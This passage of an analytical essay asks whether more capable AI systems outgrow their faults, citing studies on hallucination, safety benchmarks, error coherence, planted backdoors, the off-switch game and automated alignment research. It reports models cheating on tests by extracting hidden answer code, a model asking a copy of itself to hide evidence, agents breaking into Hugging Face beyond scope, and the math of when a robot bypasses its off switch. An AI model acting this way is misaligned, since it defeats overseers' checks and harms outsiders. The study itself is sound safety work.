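The fault has not shrunk steadily either. According to the website Aigazine, OpenAI found at least one major error in 7.3% of GPT-5's responses, 8.8% of GPT-5.1's and 5.8% of GPT-5.2's. Meanwhile, other people bear the consequences of the mistakes. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* mentions lawyers whom a court fined $5,000 for citing cases that a model had invented. The false citations may also have harmed their clients.

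Someone who wants to wait for more capable models should compare waiting with changing what developers reward, assuming equally capable models in both cases. In the exam, the stronger model that always guesses makes 7.5 false statements, and the stronger model that declines makes none. Developers can already change what they reward, and doing so helps at both levels of capability. Waiting is more reasonable for the part of the fault that comes from ignorance, though a new forecast would need a measure and a date. An example would be that by the end of 2027 the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience will answer fewer than 5% of the questions incorrectly and decline no more than 10%.

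### Cheating on tasks

A model may guess a birthday it does not know, or look for a way to pass a programming test when it cannot write a working program. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to pass tests this way so often that nobody could say how capable it was.

METR gives a model programming tasks and records how long each one takes skilled people. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the problem as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its early submissions that revealed what the final tests would check. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public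 model it had run on the same testing software.

| How METR treats the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concludes from other tests and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

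Finding hidden source code takes skill, so the result counts against the expectation that greater capability will remove the fault. If a model solves a task honestly when it can and otherwise cheats when it finds a loophole, its rate of cheating depends on both its ability to solve tasks and its ability to find loopholes, as in this invented example with 100 tasks.

| Model and tasks | Solved honestly | Loopholes found in the rest | Cheated |
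|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, ordinary tasks | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| Stronger model, ordinary tasks | 80 | 50% | 10 |
| Strongest model, ordinary tasks | 98 | 100% | 2 |
| Strongest model, harder tasks | 80 | 100% | 20 |

On ordinary tasks, cheating rises and then nearly disappears as models grow more capable, so defenders of the claim could be right in the end. But people give more capable systems harder work, and on harder tasks the strongest model cheats the most. Defenders therefore need to specify whether the tasks stay the same. The example also makes the generous assumption that the model prefers honest solutions, although a reward for passing tests gives it no reason to.

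OpenAI says that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), however, the company revised it to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to what it had permission to do in internal tests. If greater capability were enough to remove this fault, the company would have had no reason to hold the model back.

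It is also hard to say what observation would show that the fault was going away, since even a drop in cheating might not. METR says it might become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. It found the openness of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. The incidents that OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. To tell whether a model is honest or only hiding its misbehaviour, testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers do not normally have before a release. METR had more information than usual, under an agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post.

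A fall in detected cheating might mean that the fault is resolved or that it has become harder to detect, and no one can yet tell which. Undetected cheating harms people who rely on a program because it passed its tests. Better tests and rewards would help them even before a more capable model is available, although that model may find loopholes in those too.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

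Ren and colleagues looked for a general relationship between models' capability and their results on safety tests. They gave 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score is the single combination of results on which the models differ most, and it captured about 71% of the variation between them. The researchers then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and −100% means that one is the reverse of the other. A positive correlation means that more capable models tend to be safer.

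| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

More capable models were better at recognising right answers about morality and facts, but did worse on tests of what they tended to do. This fits the division by cause, since a model that fails ETHICS may not know what people consider wrong, while one that flatters a user may know the right answer. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measurements. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety, as a company might do by advertising its larger model's score on TruthfulQA.

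A defender of the claim can reply that users are safer if a larger model repeats fewer falsehoods, whatever the improvement is called. That is true of the faults these tests measure. But a high correlation between capability and test scores shows only that more capable models tend to rank higher, and even the best model may still have the fault. The correlation also does not support predictions about other kinds of faults.

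Later studies found a less consistent pattern. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models tend to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general quality and safety, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that larger reasoning models were at first better at recognizing danger, but that further growth could undo the gain by making them help too readily. Canale cites a comparison within one family of models that interpret images. As the models grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour), their reliance on one kind of shortcut fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, but their sycophancy about images rose from 72.4% to 95.3%.

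Small samples produce some of the disagreement. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools). Among seven models, those that did well on one safety test tended to do badly on another (a correlation of −0.64), but among 18 models the relation vanished (+0.02). More capable models also did worse in invented scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak secrets, but that correlation weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when the researchers added more models. One of the tests gave a higher score to a program that always answers "unsafe" than to five of the 21 real models. A safety score can therefore mislead in either direction, and neither side should rely on a single test.

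A real rise in the share of safe results can hide a growing problem. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) examined plans that models wrote for robots. Across 18 open models, the share of plans that were safe rose with model size at about half the rate of the share that would work. A separate measure of whether models attempted to avoid danger rose at only a sixth of that rate. The larger models looked safer mainly because more of their plans worked.

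Suppose a small model writes workable plans 40% of the time, and 45% of those are safe. A large model writes workable plans 80% of the time, and 50% of those are safe. The share of all plans that are both workable and safe rises from 18% to 40%. But the share that are workable and dangerous also rises, from 22% to 40%, because the small model's incompetence had kept some of its dangerous plans from working.

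### Random errors and consistent ones

If capable systems still fail, it matters how they fail. A system that makes scattered mistakes may cause accidents, while one that consistently pursues an unintended aim could do harm on purpose, and do it more skilfully as it improves. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common.

The researchers asked models the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into bias, which is the error in the model's average answer, and variance, which is the scatter around that average. The total error is the variance plus the square of the bias. They call the share that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

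Suppose the right answer is 10. A small model answers 5 half the time and 9 the other half. Its average is 7, so its squared bias is 9, its variance is 4 and its total error is 13. A larger model answers 8 or 11 equally often, so its squared bias is 0.25, its variance is 2.25 and its total error is 2.5. The larger model does better on all three measures, yet its error-incoherence (variance divided by total error) is 90%, against 31% for the small one, because its squared bias fell proportionally more than its variance.

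Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

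Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. The researchers conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

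This gives some support to people who worry less about unintended aims, but it does not show that capability removes such aims. The developers' aim was clear in these tests, since an answer was right or wrong and a program passed or failed. Hägele and colleagues say they would expect a mistake in what training rewards to dominate as other errors shrink. Suppose developers want the answer 10 but accidentally reward 12. A perfectly capable model would answer 12 every time, with zero variance and a squared bias of 4 that greater capability would not reduce. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating looks more like this case, since passing a test is not quite what the developers wanted.

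Random errors are easier to correct than bias. When the researchers averaged several answers to a question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Averaging can correct the answer to an exam question, but it can't restore a file that an agent has already deleted. It also doesn't reduce bias, because if a model always answers 12, the average of twenty answers is still 12.

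### How much correction larger models need

Canale proposes measuring a fault by the effort needed to correct it. If *N* is a model's size, the effort needed to bring a fault down to a fixed level is *aN*^*α*, where *a* and *α* differ from fault to fault. If *α* is below 1, effort grows more slowly than the model, and Canale says that "scaling helps". But if *α* is 0.5, a model 100 times larger still takes ten times as much effort to correct. For faults to disappear by themselves, the effort would have to shrink as models grow, which requires a negative *α*.

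In a trial on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, Canale estimated *α* for several faults. The last column is based on the largest model having 144 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Fault | Estimated *α* | Effort for the largest model, compared with the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | 0.8 times |
| Stated willingness to take risks | 0.48 | 11 times |
| Sycophancy | 0.89, uncertain | 83 times |

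Correcting false answers took about the same effort at every model size, while correcting the other two faults took more effort in larger models. These results come from one single-author preprint that used one training method per fault, and Canale draws no conclusion about the most advanced systems. The estimates for false answers and risk-taking also rose towards 1 among the larger models, so a forecast based on small models could be too optimistic.

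A fault that seems negligible to someone who studies only small models can account for most of the effort of correcting faults in larger ones. Suppose that, in a model of size *N*, correcting one fault takes 99*N*^0.5 units of effort and correcting another takes *N*^1.2. The second fault accounts for 1% of the total effort at size 1, about 20% at size 100, and about 86% at size 10,000.

Canale also planted a hidden fault, a bad behaviour that appeared only when the input contained a certain trigger. When the trainers knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the behaviour. When they trained the models to be safe without knowing the trigger, the behaviour survived in four of the five model sizes.

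## Leaving AI alignment to more capable systems

When Canale trained models to be safe without knowing what triggered their hidden fault, most of the models kept the fault. A developer who can't find such a fault may hope that a later system won't have it, or will be able to find it. This leaves misalignment for more capable systems to fix, much as a principle's flaws may be left to ideal conditions. People who defer the problem usually argue that capable systems will understand what their users want, that a known method works for ideally rational systems, or that AI systems will do the remaining alignment research.

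### Understanding an aim and having it

Capable systems have learned a great deal about human values. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recounts that in 2019 leading researchers were still debating whether an AI could ever learn them. The best-known systems of the time learned by trial and error. AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, which could not have taught it that people resent being lied to. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, where such facts are common. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that training on this writing produces something that "understands human values fairly innately".

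But someone can understand what people want without wanting to provide it, as a confidence trickster does. A model learns from text to predict what people would approve of, but whether it acts on those predictions depends on what the later stages of training reward. In Ren and colleagues' tests, more capable models did better on moral knowledge but worse on sycophancy. Yudkowsky likewise separated the question of which goal to give an AI, which he answered with coherent extrapolated volition, from how to make the AI pursue it.

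In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann 2026) quotes findings from METR's investigation of the attack. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", then continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". A model's written reasoning is an imperfect record of what caused its behaviour, but this agent had already stated OpenAI's wishes correctly, so a better understanding of them would hardly have helped.

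The strongest claim that alignment will come "by default" is that capability alone will bring it, with no alignment training. Garriga-Alonso makes the weaker claim that present methods will be enough, and left a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative research. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has also become more optimistic. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment.

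Garriga-Alonso's main reason is that developers improve their models in small steps, so they can correct mistakes in the next version. This is a better argument than the one from understanding, because it includes a process that removes faults. But that process consists of people working on the faults, so the argument doesn't support the strongest claim.

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, takes a middle position in *Alignment is not solved*. He recalls worrying behaviour in some early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards: OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited tests instead of solving the problems. He still thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable. His colleague Evan Hubinger is gloomier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, but he also considers most current models "pretty well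 aligned". The two sides largely agree about today's models but disagree about how much today's success proves. Leike told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because models are not yet really superhuman and people can still check what they do.

Anthropic's own record is mixed. After its models broke into outside organisations during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found that what it calls biased reasoning had declined over time across its production models. It suspects that changes in training caused the decline. If so, greater capability alone does not explain it. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release audits gave no indication of misalignment this severe.

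One of the seven questions about a deferred flaw concerns its cause. The argument from understanding answers it only for faults that come from misreading a request, such as deleting the wrong folder. For other faults, the argument works only if "understanding" people's wishes is taken to include caring about them, which assumes the fault is absent. Repeated correction gives some reason to expect faults to shrink from one version to the next, but it does not establish whether the gains will last once people can no longer recognise mistakes. Nor does it specify what observation, by what date, would show that the gains had not lasted. Some of the harm also falls on outsiders, since Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

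### A robot that lets people switch it off

Some researchers have looked for a design under which a more rational system would also be a safer one. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) addresses the worry that a robot with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The paper proposes a robot that instead tries to do whatever is best for a particular person but is uncertain what that is. If she reaches for the switch, the robot has evidence that its plan is bad for her.

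In the game, the robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch. It can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If the human always knows whether the action is good, she allows it only when it is, so waiting yields 6 on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that, with a human who never errs, waiting is never worse than the other options and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

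But people make mistakes, so suppose the human chooses wrongly at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting yields 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. When *e* is 40%, this equals 2, the same as acting at once. If she makes mistakes more often than that, the robot does better by bypassing the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of belief and error.

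The 40% limit falls as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. If *p* is the probability it assigns to the action being good, acting yields 20*p* − 10 and waiting yields 10*p* − 10*e*. Waiting is therefore better only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, that is, when the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be if it acts.

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, human never errs | Waiting, human errs 5% of the time | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
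|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 9 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |

A more capable robot will usually know more about what people want, so its reason to wait weakens as it improves. This does no harm if the robot's confidence is justified. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

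The danger is that the robot will be overconfident. Suppose the true probability is 0.6, but because of a programmer's mistake the robot calculates with 0.99. It bypasses a human who errs 5% of the time, and gets 2 on average instead of the 5.5 it would have got by waiting. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes cases in which errors in the robot's account of what is valuable remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. Carey concludes that obedience should depend on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly, rather than on the programmers getting the robot's whole prior or account of value right.

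A switch that the robot cannot bypass would be one such safeguard. In the example, it lowers the expected value by 0.4 if the robot's 99% is justified (from 9.8 to 9.4) and raises it by 3.5 if the true figure is 60% (from 2 to 5.5). The switch is worth having if the chance that the robot is overconfident in this way is more than about 10%. It is unclear whether anyone could build such a switch for a system much more capable than its builders.

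Even if a human were perfectly rational, a robot could still mistake her goals. Suppose a robot sees its owner put the kettle on. She may want tea specifically, or she may want any hot drink, in which case the coffee machine would have done just as well. If the two aims were equally likely beforehand, and she chooses at random between equally good actions, the robot should now give "tea" a probability of two-thirds. Greater rationality cannot raise that figure. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for a standard method of inferring goals from behaviour. Watching her for longer would help, unless the same actions are always best for both aims.

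The game also assumes that the robot maximises expected utility, which means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the highest total. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues deny that rational agents must do this. Someone may be unable to rank a job as a lawyer against one as a musician, even if one of them paid an extra £100 a year, without being irrational. If they are right, a system could be very capable without maximising expected utility. Neither the proof that it will defer nor the argument that it is bound to resist being switched off would then apply to it, because both rely on that assumption.

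The game does well on the question of stipulation because it derives the robot's deference from stated assumptions and shows when the robot no longer has reason to defer. It is less reassuring about the route, because the reason to defer weakens as the robot improves, and the game doesn't establish whether developers can meet the assumptions and keep meeting them. Deference also has a drawback in the meantime, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more options. A fair comparison with Carey's small module would have to assume equally careful programmers for both designs. Because the game is a mathematical model, it gives no date by which anyone could check it.

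### Having AI systems do the research

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an AXRP podcast episode from that month, the team hoped to solve alignment for superintelligent systems within four years. It would first build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at a human level, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike told another podcast, 80,000 Hours, that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. For example, a person may be able to check a mathematical proof that they could not have found.

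The four years end in mid-2027. Leike has since moved to Anthropic, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives a newer target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This target covers AI research in general, so a system could meet it by making other models more capable without making any of them safer.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people alone may not be able to do alignment research in time. If AI systems speed up the research that makes AI more capable, while safety research still depends on a small number of humans, safety will fall behind. He also thinks it is easier to build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best experts than to build an aligned superintelligence, so developers should aim for the easier goal first.

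Carlsmith divides research by how people can check it. In some work, they can check whether a number went up. In ordinary science, they can test claims fairly well with experiments and proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can do little except think about the answer, and their record is much weaker. He would automate experimental alignment research first, then use it to test ways of checking the rest. He thinks this has a real chance of working but could easily fail, because people may be unable to judge the results, the AI systems may scheme (secretly work against the people overseeing them), or developers may not spend enough time and money.

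Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested the part of this plan that is easiest to check. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce, one at a time, in small open models with at most 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score, then tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the test questions. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

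The score was the geometric mean of the results on three to five tests, which penalises uneven progress. With just two tests, a method that closed 64% of the gap to a perfect result on one and 36% on the other would score 48%, slightly below the ordinary average of 50%. A method that closed the whole gap on one and none on the other would score 0.

The agents reduced all ten faults. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

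The comparison between the agents and human researchers is less informative than it looks. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But only the agents could test and revise their methods. Their result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. If 150 methods were equally good, and random error typically moved a score by 2 points, the highest would look about 5 points better than it was. On deception, Anthropic contrasts the agents' 85% with an average of 20% for the human proposals, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

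They also ran a trial closer to what Carlsmith has in mind. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 produced some 2,400 training examples, and training on them closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 was only slightly less capable than Opus 4.8 (156 against 158 on Epoch's index of capabilities), so we learn little from the trial about what happens when the difference is large. The trial is also evidence against the strongest claim about alignment by default, because the early version was already highly capable, yet most of the measured safety gap closed only after further alignment training.

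Chen and colleagues studied only faults that existing tests can measure, and they did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the monitoring, so the monitor may share the agents' blind spots. Anthropic's blog has a version of the study with a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

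Earlier results point the same way. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) used an automated agent to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes agents that looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision, and reports that they outperformed human researchers. But both projects came from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, so neither is an independent replication.

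Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, object that the most important parts of alignment research cannot be scored automatically. Someone has to judge, for instance, what good results on honesty tests imply about how a more capable system will behave once people rely on it. People often judge such questions wrongly, so agents that learn from reviewers' approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. This could happen even if no agent is scheming. If this objection is right, Leike's principle that checking work is easier than producing it fails for the most important parts of alignment research.

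Their other main worry is about combining evidence. Suppose people think a new system is as likely to be scheming as not, and ten studies then find nothing wrong. An honest system would pass every study, while a scheming one would have a 50% chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, a schemer has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten, so the probability that the system is scheming falls from 50% to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption, so that a schemer that passes one passes them all, the probability falls only to 33%. Agents that have the same training are especially likely to produce studies with a common flaw, and Bowkis and colleagues think people will struggle to notice it.

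Carlsmith accepts that people judge conceptual research badly and hopes that experiments will improve their methods of checking it. Bowkis and colleagues also want experiments but doubt that developers can rely on correcting errors afterwards. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light until further experiments corrected them, but a company that wrongly believes a system is safe may release it before anyone discovers the error.

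Some faults have no test until they cause trouble. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduces the behaviours that led to the attack on Hugging Face and finds that current alignment tests do not screen for most of them. Automated researchers cannot improve a score that nobody has defined. Großmann argues that no one can solve alignment once and for all, because people's values change, partly under the influence of AI, and because systems that each behave well may still do harm together.

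Automated research addresses one cause of the problem, the shortage of researchers' time, and there is now evidence that it reduces faults for which good tests exist. But a plan that begins with a trustworthy AI researcher assumes much of what the research is supposed to deliver. Carlsmith partly avoids this by starting with work that people can check, though it is unclear how far they can get from there. Companies will also be able to use the same AI labour to make systems more capable, where feedback is easier to get, so safety research could speed up and still fall behind capabilities research. If a company then relied on a mistaken safety assessment, people outside it would share the harm.

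Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that could test this deferral. One team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so a low detection rate would be more informative than a high one. A developer could promise to keep people in charge of safety assessments unless reviewers catch, say, 95% of the planted errors by the end of 2027.
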